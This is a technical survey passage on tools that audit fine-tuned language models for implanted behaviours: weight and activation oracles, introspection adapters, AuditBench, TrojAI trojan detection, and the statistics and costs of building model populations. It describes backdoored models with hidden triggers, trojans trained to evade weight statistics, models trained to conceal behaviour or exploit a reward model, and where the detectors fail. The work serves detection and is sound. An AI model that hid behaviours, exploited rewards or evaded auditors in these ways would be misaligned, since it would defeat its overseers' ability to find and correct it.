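Training a meta-model requires an input, a label, a loss and a split. The input can be a network's full weights, its offset Δ from a base model, or its activations on some text. The label is the known property, which may be a number, a category or a sentence. The loss measures how far the meta-model's answer is from the label, and the split determines which networks are held out of training.

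In several recent tools, the language model under study also produces the description. Researchers fine-tune many copies of one base model, each with its own implant, and then train a single extra LoRA adapter, T, that has to work with all of them. For copy i, with offset Δᵢ and correct description yᵢ, the training minimises

loss = average over all copies of −log p(yᵢ | question, W_base + Δᵢ + T)

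Training changes only T. Every copy gets the same question and the same T, so any differences in their answers must come from their offsets. If one copy keeps mentioning tidal pools and another always picks the cheapest house, T has to make each copy name its own habit.

T can also lower this loss by memorising the training models. When Boëlle and colleagues trained T, the loss fell below 0.01 within 300 steps, meaning T gave each correct token a probability of about 99%. Its performance on AuditBench peaked early and then declined slightly. To make memorising harder, they averaged the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models and trained T to describe both behaviours at once. When 75% of the training examples were such mixtures, the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points.

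### Learned representations of weights

Earlier meta-models worked on much smaller networks. Around 2022, Schürholt and colleagues developed *hyper-representations*, which are short codes from an autoencoder trained to compress a network's weights and then reconstruct them. The loss is mainly the reconstruction error, so training the autoencoder needs no labels. A simple model can then predict properties such as the network's accuracy from its code. Their 2024 successor, SANE (sequential autoencoder for neural embeddings), splits a network into a sequence of small pieces and trains on short stretches of that sequence, which makes it practical for larger networks and more varied model zoos.

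More recent work has moved towards adapters and shared benchmarks. *Adapters as Data* (2026) cites Weight-CLIP, which aligns model representations with dataset representations, and a position paper that calls for common evaluation standards. *W2T* (2026) describes collections of 10,000 or more LoRA adapters, including 11,788 each trained on a single image.

Adapters add another symmetry to the permutations described earlier. A LoRA update is a product BA, and different pairs of matrices can have the same product. For example, the column (2, 4) times the row (3, 1) gives the same matrix as the column (1, 2) times the row (6, 2). A meta-model that takes B and A as separate inputs must learn that both pairs represent the same update, unless the builder first converts them to a standard form. The adapter T avoids this problem because the fine-tuned model uses only the product.

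Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about another network's raw weights, without a base model for comparison. Their population contained about 4,400 transformers with roughly 2,000 weights each. It included ten kinds of deliberate but harmless fault and no trojans. They then tested the language model on 50 trojaned and 50 clean networks.

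They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The oracle reached 0.93 on a standard trojan and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds. In the mixed test, it was more consistent than a statistic designed by hand for the standard trojan:

| Kind of trojan | Weight oracle | Hand-designed statistic |
|---|---|---|
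| Standard, with the trigger at the start | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Trained to evade weight statistics | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Very weak | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger at the end | 0.74 | 0.52 |

If the mixed test also used 50 trojaned networks, each row depends on only 12 or 13 of them, so the small differences mean little. The larger differences suggest that the oracle learned something beyond one statistic. However, one of the harmless training faults routed information through the network in a similar way to the standard trojan, and the oracle did worst on the trojan that mostly avoids this route. At the threshold that caught 94% of standard trojans, the oracle also flagged 20% of clean networks.

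### How activation oracles are trained

Researchers can train an activation oracle without a population of fine-tuned models by varying the text instead of the model. Karvonen and colleagues drew their examples from three sources: questions about system prompts, seven sets of yes-or-no classification questions, and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after a passage. The prediction task can supply unlimited examples because the text contains the answers.

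The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation vector v. At that position, the researchers add a rescaled v to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the added vector is (6, 8). The oracle therefore receives the direction of v but not its length. When v is the difference between two models, the oracle has no direct measure of how large that difference is.

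All the fine-tuned models were held out. Among them were 20 Gemma models that give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On Llama models that follow secret encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier white-box method scored 52%. More varied training questions usually helped, and 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test had their best result with all three sources.

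These results show that an oracle trained only on a base model can work on that model's fine-tuned versions. They don't show transfer between base models, because the researchers trained four separate oracles and used each one only on its own base model and that model's fine-tuned versions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* identifies problems with both the system-prompt questions and the token-prediction task in the training data, and predicts that improving the token-prediction task would bring the largest gains.

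### Tools that describe what fine-tuning changed

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) applies the adapter method described above to two large but narrow populations. In the first, each model had a hidden interest, such as basketball, that appeared only when a message began with a particular numerical code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 models and tested it on 100 with new interests. The adapter's answers on Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 out of 5, as graded by a language model, compared with 1.21 when the models were asked directly. When an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger, the average was still 4.66.

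The second population had learned invented news stories, and its adapter had to state the headline behind them. After training on 8,760 models, it averaged 4.22 on 100 new ones. But when Goel and colleagues tested each adapter on the other population, the adapter for interests scored 1.25 on news and the adapter for news scored 1.22 on interests, both close to the scores without an adapter. Even with thousands of training models, each adapter had evidently learned to give one kind of answer. An adapter trained to report the numerical code instead of the interest failed on all 100 test models for each of the five base models.

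Shenoy and colleagues used fewer models and more kinds of behaviour. They built 682 models in eight categories, which included harmful role-play, fixed decision rules and quirks that appear only rarely. In experiments with Qwen3-14B, they varied how many categories the adapter saw:

| Categories in training | Correct descriptions, new behaviours from the training categories | Correct descriptions, AuditBench |
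|---|---|---|
| One | 20.5% | 1.9% |
| Five | – | 10.0% |
| Seven | 64.4% | No further clear gain |

Adding categories also added models, which could also have caused the improvement, although Shenoy and colleagues report that the number of behaviours within a category matters less. The choice of categories also mattered. On Llama 3.3 70B, adding models with harmless role-play to the training set lowered the rate of correct descriptions for one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harmful behaviour.

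Their adapter also had partial success with more complex models. With the adapter, the rebuilt reward-model exploiter from the auditing games named 16 of its 52 habits, compared with two without it. Fifteen of the 16 had been trained in directly, and the model had picked up the other by generalising. It never named the aim that connected the habits, possibly because the adapter had been trained on models with one reportable behaviour each.

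*LoRAcles* trained up to 100,000 LoRA adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then trained a language model to answer questions about those documents from the adapters' weights. The documents supply the labels, so no behaviours have to be designed. The tool set a new record on AuditBench and had some success in naming triggers defined by meaning, but it often describes behaviours that aren't there and tends to find only the most prominent change. *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, the documentation for a set of related experiments, reports that a version trained on 25,000 adapters gave at least one correct description for 17 of the 56 AuditBench models.

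### A ladder of held-out splits

These scores are hard to compare because the test models differ from the training models in different ways. Researchers can make the differences explicit by holding out one factor after another:

| New in the test models | Claim that a good score supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The tool recognises a known implant in a new training run | Average grade of 4.60 out of 5 for known language tasks |
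| Implant | The tool can describe new behaviours of a familiar kind | 4.76 out of 5 for new hidden interests |
| Recipe | The tool recognises a behaviour however the builder instilled it | From near-perfect to almost no correct reports |
| Base model | The trained tool works on other model families | No comparable test |

In the first example, Boëlle and colleagues trained one model on each of 987 language tasks. For 90 of the tasks, they trained a second model on a separate half of the data and used it for testing. The correct description of every test model therefore also appeared in training, so a tool could succeed by finding the most similar training model and repeating its label. The test is useful for checking stability, but it can't show whether a tool can describe anything new.

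The second claim depends on how similar the new implants are to those the tool was trained on. Goel and colleagues' adapter could handle a new hidden interest but not an implanted news story. Holding out whole categories of behaviour is therefore a harder test than holding out individual behaviours.

The recipe result comes from *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026). They applied Shenoy and colleagues' published adapter to eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and measured the share of 100 prompts for which at least one of five answers described the model's fine-tuned behaviour. The share was 1.00 for a model that inserts French phrases and 0.00 for one that switches to French entirely. When they reconstructed the adapter's default training split, the training set included the French-phrase behaviour and another behaviour that scored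 1.00. They could not confirm that the published adapter used this split. If it did, the two scores of 1.00 show only that the adapter can identify behaviours it was trained on.

Even that recognition failed when they changed only the LoRA settings used to train the French-phrase model. The score fell from near-perfect to almost nothing. Other changes did much less harm. Boëlle and colleagues' standard adapter, trained on rank-1 models, averaged 3.95 on new rank-1 models and 3.89 on rank-64 models. Goel and colleagues also found good transfer to higher ranks, but weaker transfer to full fine-tuning for Qwen3-4B. Good results on new ranks therefore do not show that a tool will work on new training recipes in general.

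AuditBench changes both the implants and the recipe. The drop from 64.4% to about 10% for Qwen3-14B could come from either change, or from the training against confession. To separate them, researchers could train a tool on one set of implants and one recipe, then test it on all four combinations of familiar and new implants with familiar and new recipes. The sample size for each factor is the number of new implants or new recipes tested, so a test with one new recipe has a sample size of one for recipes, however many models it includes.

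None of these language-model tools has been through the last test in the table. An adapter's matrices must match the dimensions of the base model's layers, and even models of the same size may represent information in different directions. *LoRAcles* trained separate tools for Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B, and *LoRAcle* is another version for a 30-billion-weight coding model. Success on several base models therefore shows that the training method can be reused, but not that any one trained tool can be. ProbeX has the same limitation.

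Holding out clean models would test for false alarms, a serious weakness of these tools. Every model in Shenoy and colleagues' training population had a trained-in behaviour, so "nothing unusual" was never the right answer. Across Kutsyk and Zieliński's eight models, 59% of the adapter's responses described a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have. On two models where the adapter got nothing or almost nothing right, the figure was at least 99%.

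Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a new reporting adapter for every model under study, using that model's own fine-tuning data. This lowered the rate of invented behaviours to 29% and produced some correct answers for every model. But an auditor must have the fine-tuning data, and the tool no longer benefits from a population of models.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Auditors ultimately want to find behaviour that arose by accident. The main argument for practising on implanted behaviours is that the answers are known. Goel and colleagues point out that building a pair of models with a known difference is much easier than discovering the difference between two existing models. Builders can also train matched clean models and adjust how often the behaviour appears, which is impossible for a behaviour they have not yet identified.

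The main argument against transfer is that models may store natural behaviour differently from behaviour trained in deliberately. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* shows that keeping only the largest rank-1 part of each weight difference can isolate an AuditBench behaviour while removing the training that conceals it. A behaviour learned gradually during pretraining may not be so compact, and there is no earlier model to use for calculating a weight difference.

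Shenoy and colleagues tested one part of this argument. They used two AuditBench models as base models, fine-tuned copies of them to have other behaviours, and trained adapters to report only the added behaviours. The adapters then made the two starting models describe their original hidden behaviours in 8% and 10% of responses. When the same behaviours came from fine-tuning done after the adapter was trained, the rates were 22% and 26%. The adapters were therefore less than half as successful when the behaviour was part of the base. Both behaviours were still implanted, so the experiment isolates the effect of the missing offset and does not test whether natural behaviour is also less compact.

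Accidental side effects of fine-tuning are closer to natural behaviour than deliberately implanted behaviours are. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 adapters that other people had published for Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They gave each fine-tuned model and its base 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware, and measured whether fine-tuning had made the model more or less likely to comply. They used these measurements as labels and put all adapters from the same uploader in the same part of the split.

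They then trained a new type of introspection adapter, which processes the base model's output separately from the fine-tuning update, to say whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither. The table compares its accuracy with that of always giving the most common training label:

| Test | Qwen, most common label | Qwen, adapter | Gemma, most common label | Gemma, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
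| New models, familiar categories | 64.6% | 72.6% | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| Familiar models, new categories | 43.7% | 66.9% | 45.0% | 61.2% |
| New models, new categories | 48.4% | 56.3% | 51.0% | 51.9% |

The middle row has the largest gains, but they are also the easiest to explain without any insight into the model. A model that became riskier in nine categories probably became riskier in the other four, so a tool that recognises the model can guess the answer. The gains on new models are smaller, and for Gemma they nearly disappear when the categories are also new. The test set had only about 21 models, so these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that some signal carries over to changes nobody planted.

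### Testing explanations with counterfactual experiments

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied behaviour in ordinary released models, with no implant or extra fine-tuning. Instead of known answers, they used *counterfactual* experiments, in which they changed one part of a prompt and measured whether the behaviour changed. Some of these researchers had also helped build the activation oracles.

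CHIVE, an automated pipeline, started with 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of the responses, then tested possible causes with about 10 to 15 edited prompts. For example, one prompt asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the wrong range for the function's output. When Claude renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained the error. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

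The researchers then turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims were plausible because the agent had thought them worth testing. After removing vague, confounded and unrepeatable cases, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

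Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either unaided or with up to five uses of one white-box tool. The tool was an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes activations in ordinary sentences.

No tool improved the predictions. Across the settings tested on Gemma, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The result was similar for Qwen3-8B, for predictors from OpenAI and Google, and for the full set of claims before filtering.

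The tools influenced the predictions, but their helpful and misleading outputs cancelled out. Their output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the predictor can already read. In a model with a secret word, by contrast, the word may appear in the activations even though nothing in the prompt refers to it, so it stands out.

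This is strong evidence that success on implants does not guarantee success elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the cause is how models store natural behaviour, because the task changed along with the behaviour. In an auditing game the task is to find what a model is hiding, while in CHIVE it is to judge whether a specific edit would matter. Researchers could separate these explanations by writing CHIVE-style claims about AuditBench models, for example that contextual optimism would disappear if the user no longer seemed to work at Anthropic. If the tools didn't help there either, the type of question would be the more likely explanation.

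The study also covers only behaviour that a clean edit to the prompt can explain. It excludes steering and other interventions because these would come close to running the experiment itself. It is also unknown how well any tool could do, since some outcomes may be unpredictable without a test.

A common defence of interpretability tools is that they suggest hypotheses for researchers to check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. This is only four cases, but they suggest that choosing between hypotheses may often be harder than thinking of them.

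CHIVE can also supply training data, so tools can be trained without implants. The researchers used about 22,000 investigations to train Qwen3-8B to predict whether an edit would change its own behaviour. They also trained a much larger Qwen model on investigations that model had run itself. Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including some based on a different source of prompts. They also improved on a separate test in which they had to say whether a hint in the prompt had changed their answer.

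To test whether this skill involves access to a model's own internals, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The training therefore produced a useful predictor of natural behaviour, but there was no sign that the predictor relied on access to the model's internals.

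## How many models are needed and what they cost

Testing a tool on new behaviours, recipes and base models takes many models. Models that share a behaviour or a base model provide less evidence than the same number of models that differ in both. For example, a tool that finds flattery in one model will probably find it in another that learned flattery from different data.

### Effective sample size

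Suppose that a population has m families of k models each. Every score has variance σ², scores within a family have correlation r, and scores from different families are independent. The average score of one family then has variance

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Averaging over m families divides this by m. The average of n unrelated models has variance σ²/n, and setting the two variances equal gives the *effective sample size*:

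n = mk / (1 + (k − 1)r)

AuditBench has 14 behaviours with four variants each. If r is 0.5, its 56 models are worth 56 / 2.5 = 22.4 unrelated ones. A standard error that treats all 56 as independent would be too small by a factor of about 1.6. The answer depends heavily on r:

| Correlation within a behaviour | Effective sample size of 56 models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 22.4 |
| 0.8 | 16.5 |
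| 1 | 14 |

The value of 0.5 for r is an assumption, but r is probably not close to zero. In AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.), the default agent found concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs across the four variants, and therefore in at least 12 of the 16 runs for each variant, but it found deference to users in only 17 of 64. Two behaviours are too few to calculate r. A builder can estimate it from a pilot study as the share of the variation in models' success rates that comes from differences between behaviours.

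More variants can't make up for too few behaviours. The effective sample size n never exceeds m/r, however large k becomes, and for 14 behaviours at r = 0.5 that limit is 28. Doubling AuditBench to 112 models would raise n to only 24.9 if the builders made eight variants of every behaviour, but to 44.8 if they added 14 new behaviours instead.

All this applies to a tool's average score. In a comparison between recipes, the correlation is an advantage, because differences in difficulty between behaviours cancel out. If two recipes each implant the same m behaviours, the difference between their average scores has variance

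2σ²(1 − r) / m

At r = 0.5, this variance is half what it would be if each recipe implanted different behaviours. AuditBench's crossed design is therefore better for comparing recipes than for estimating how often a tool would find a new behaviour.

The figure of 22 also does not account for the other ways AuditBench's models are related. It applies to claims about new behaviours implanted in Llama 3.3 70B with the same training methods. For claims about other base models, the Llama suite has a sample size of one.

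### Which models to add

The best addition depends on the claim:

| Claim | Models to add |
|---|---|
| The tool can find new behaviours | More behaviours, with few variants of each |
| The tool works for other training methods | More recipes, each applied to the same behaviours |
| The tool works on other model families | Base models with separate pretraining |
| Two recipes give different results for reasons other than chance | More seeds for each recipe |

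A new behaviour usually costs more than a new variant, because the builder needs new training data, test prompts and a way to judge the responses. Let F be this fixed cost and V the cost of making and testing one model. For a given budget, the average score is most precise when the number of variants per behaviour is

k = √((F/V) × (1 − r)/r)

If a new behaviour costs nine times as much as a model, the best number of variants is six at r = 0.2, three at r = 0.5, and one or two at r = 0.8.

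Extra seeds barely improve an estimate of the average across combinations of behaviour and recipe, but they matter for any claim about a single combination. A builder who can't afford to repeat every combination could train a second seed for a random quarter of them. In AuditBench this would take 14 more models, and the 14 pairs would show how much results vary between training runs of the same combination.

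### Training

Builders can estimate the compute needed for training from the model's size and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight per token. LoRA needs about four because it doesn't calculate updates for the frozen weights, and DPO needs about eight because it also runs a frozen copy of the model for comparison. An A100, a widely used data-centre GPU, performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 40% of its top speed.

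The table applies these figures to several populations. Only the time in the first row is a reported one:

| Model | Training data | GPU hours per model |
|---|---|---|
| 127-million-weight language model from *What Survives the Reset* | 100 million words | 0.7 |
| GPT-2 from the phase-transition zoo | 2.29 billion tokens | 4 |
| Pythia with 410 million weights | 300 billion tokens | 1,600 |
| LoRA adapter for AuditBench's 70-billion-weight model | 40,000 documents | 12 |
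| Integrated DPO on a 1-billion-weight model | 378,000 preference pairs | 7 |

The GPT-2 estimate uses Schürholt and colleagues' token count and a size of 124 million weights, although their models vary in width. The last two rows assume 500 tokens per document and 1,000 per preference pair.

By these estimates, training all 264 GPT-2 models would take about 1,000 GPU hours, while training nine extra seeds of the Pythia model would take about 15,000. The AuditBench adapter takes less than 1% of the GPU hours of one Pythia run, even though its base model is 170 times larger, because it trains on 15,000 times fewer tokens. Integrated DPO is practical for a model with a billion weights, but it would take around 470 GPU hours per implant for one with 70 billion.

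The final training runs may be only a small part of the computing a project uses. For models that analyse satellite images, *UniverSat* (2026) reports about 240 GPU hours for training the model and about 30,000 for the whole project, including preliminary experiments. *TerraMind* (2025), which also covers satellite images, reports 9,216 GPU hours for one final model and about 30,000 for all pretraining. Matching expression rates will probably add substantial overhead too, since builders have to tune each recipe separately.

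### Rejected and surplus models

Some of the models a builder trains never enter the population. The best records of this come from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, started in 2019 to research trojan detection. Its test teams built 27 datasets of models that classify images, analyse text, detect malware or perform other tasks. These datasets contain 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

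Another 28,235 models were left over, or 59% of the combined total. More than half of them came from one round in March 2021, in which the models classified reviews as positive or negative. That round kept 2,664 models and left over 15,464.

Reese and colleagues explain that the leftover models, 85% of those in this round, either missed the accuracy criteria or were extras from training trojaned models in bulk. They don't say how many belonged to each group, so the failure rate is unknown. The US standards institute NIST, which ran the tests, published the leftovers as *Trojan Detection Software Challenge - Leftovers*, and its description also lists low trojan success rates and unspecified "other reasons". NIST's page for the round, *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021*, gives the thresholds as 80% accuracy on ordinary text and 95% on text with the trigger. The builders needed between one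 attempt for each model they kept, if every leftover was an extra, and about seven, if every leftover had failed.

File sizes suggest that the selection was not random. The leftover models from this round average 8 MB and the kept models average 13 MB, so the two groups probably contain different mixes of architectures. A detector's score on the published models may therefore differ from its score on all the models the builders trained.

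The accuracy requirement was still useful. A badly trained clean model may consistently confuse two classes, much as a trojaned model does when the input contains its trigger. Reese and colleagues report that such errors caused many false alarms throughout the programme. Accurate models reduce this confounding, though the test teams could not eliminate it.

A builder who needs N models and expects a fraction p to pass must train about N/p models. With Pando's pass rate of about 90%, 720 accepted models would take about 800 attempts. If only seven in 13 pass, as in the screening of AuditBench's Qwen models, 56 accepted models would take 104 attempts. Recording why each trained model was left out would distinguish planned extras from failures.

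### Storage

TrojAI's 19,264 models take up 3,258.6 GB, an average of 169 MB each, and the leftovers take up another 1,232.3 GB. Model size varies widely by dataset. The 714 models in one dataset, which steer an agent through a simple grid world, average 0.3 MB, while the 24 in one language-model dataset average 12.7 GB. Language models make up 1% of the main collection but use 25% of its storage.

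Saving checkpoints can take more storage than adding models. In *Model Zoos*, Schürholt and colleagues saved most networks 51 times. At four bytes per weight, all the checkpoints of 2,560 small MNIST networks take only 1.3 GB. Saving 1,000 ResNet-18 networks 51 times each takes about 2.3 TB. A builder who doesn't plan to study training could keep only the final ResNet-18 weights, which take 45 GB.

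Even so, storage is rarely the main obstacle, since one four-terabyte drive could hold all the models in TrojAI's 27 datasets. The greater problem is that builders make too few large models. The test set for the 12.7 GB models had only 12 members. If half of them have trojans, a detector that guesses at random would reach an AUROC of 0.8 about 5% of the time. On the 504 test models of the March 2021 round, it would exceed 0.54 about as often.

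### Evaluation

Testing an automated auditor on 56 models with 13 sets of tools and 16 runs each takes

56 × 13 × 16 = 11,648 runs

In AuditBench, the agent generates 25,000 tokens per run before making its final guesses, or about 291 million for the full design. This count excludes the tools' output, which includes the target model's replies, and any tokens the agent rereads. If an agent produces its 25,000 tokens in 50 equal turns and reprocesses all its earlier ones at every turn, it reads another 612,500 tokens per run. Storing intermediate results can make this rereading much cheaper.

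Some tools also need preparation. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri, the automated system for test conversations, with 106 different instructions on each of the 56 models before the agent could use its summaries, which makes 5,936 conversations. Mistakes add more work. For example, repeating the full set of tests on 28 retrained KTO models takes 5,824 runs.

Builders can save most by reducing the number of runs per model. Suppose models' true success rates average 35.5%, as in AuditBench, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. Differences between models contribute 0.1225 to the variance of each score, while chance differences between runs contribute only 0.007 with 16 runs per model and 0.027 with four. Reducing the runs from 16 to four would cut the cost by three quarters but raise the standard error of the overall average by at most 7%. The money saved might be better spent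 on new behaviours. Estimates for individual models would lose more precision, because the standard error for a model with a true success rate of 50% would double from 12.5 to 25 points.

Preliminary tests that use little computing power also help. On their 12 development models, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model judge whether a tool's output was informative, because running the full agent for every design choice was impractical. Leaving combinations of models and tools out of the final experiment is riskier. Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles on all their distilled students but, because of limited computing power, tried steering and the two lenses on only some of them. These tools need to be compared using only the students that all of them were tested on.

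### Cheaper models and what they give up

Builders can also make the models themselves more cheaply, at the expense of some of the evidence:

| Saving | What the builder gives up |
|---|---|
| Small models | Behaviours that require a capable model |
| Adapters on one base model | Variation in pretraining |
| Distillation from existing organisms | Direct control over what each model learns |
| Several checkpoints from each run | Independence between examples |
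| Public models | Reliable labels and controlled training |
| Generated weights | A known training history |

TrojAI's builders trained models from scratch where they could, so that different seeds would produce very different weights. They fine-tuned existing models for the language-model rounds, where training from scratch was too expensive. Reese and colleagues note that fine-tuning many models from one source makes trojans much easier to detect from the weights. Training adapters on one base model therefore saves compute but can make a weight-based detector look better than it would on unrelated models.

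Distillation avoids repeating a long post-training stage, but a student may be harder to interpret than its teacher even when it shows the behaviour just as often. The builder must also check each student. Szablewski and colleagues excluded one of their 96 students because its answers were incoherent.

Public models cost almost nothing to collect. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) trained a meta-model on downloaded networks with a total of 171 billion weights, without building a zoo first. But uploaders often don't document how they trained their models, and a collection may contain many related models. Public models can help a meta-model learn general patterns, but they are poor test cases when nobody knows the right answer.

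### Generated weights

A more ambitious way to save compute is to have one network generate the weights of others. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* lists this as one of the field's three main branches. Hanna, Falk and colleagues (2026) applied it to satellite images in *GeoSANE*, training an autoencoder similar to SANE on the weights of 103 existing models. To generate a new model, they encoded an ordinary image classifier, picked a random point near its code, and decoded that point into weights. They made ten candidates from each starting model, kept the best three and fine-tuned them for 50 epochs.

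Damian Borth said on The TWIML AI Podcast's *Why Models Are AI's Next Training Dataset with Damian Borth* (2026) that his group needed 350 GPU hours to match a model that took 12,000. The larger figure comes from *TerraFM* (2025), which reports about 12,000 GPU hours for 200 epochs of pretraining on 64 GPUs. The group's paper, *GeoSANE*, doesn't give the smaller figure and reports only that the autoencoder trained for 150 epochs on one H100 GPU. On a single GPU, 350 hours would be about 15 days, which is plausible.

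The performance part of the claim has better support. After fine-tuning, the generated models beat TerraFM on two of four standard tests and lost on the other two, with differences of at most 1.1 points.

The 34-fold difference in compute is still a poor measure of how much the method saves. The 350 hours do not include training the 103 source models, which other groups had already done. TerraFM also took more compute than some similar models. *RAMEN* (2025), another model for satellite images, took about 800 GPU hours to pretrain, and UniverSat's 240 would be less than the figure Borth gave for his own method. These models differ in size, data and hardware, so none of the comparisons is exact.

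Generating models has further drawbacks for a controlled population. Borth described the generated weights as "blurry", like the output of early image generators, because the decoder reproduces broad patterns better than fine detail. The models need fine-tuning to recover, and a detector might learn to recognise the decoder's errors instead of an implant. Borth also acknowledged that his group's earlier method needed about 1,000 purpose-trained networks before it could generate a new one.

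Generated models are also related to each other, because all the candidates from one starting model come from nearby codes. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, even thousands of them provide no more evidence than two unrelated models. The source collection has the same problem on a smaller scale, since 19 of its listed models belong to one series and at least four entries appear twice.

*GeoSANE* also doesn't test whether a property such as a trojan survives the process. A builder could check this by generating models from trojaned and clean starting networks, then measuring how often the trigger still works before and after fine-tuning.
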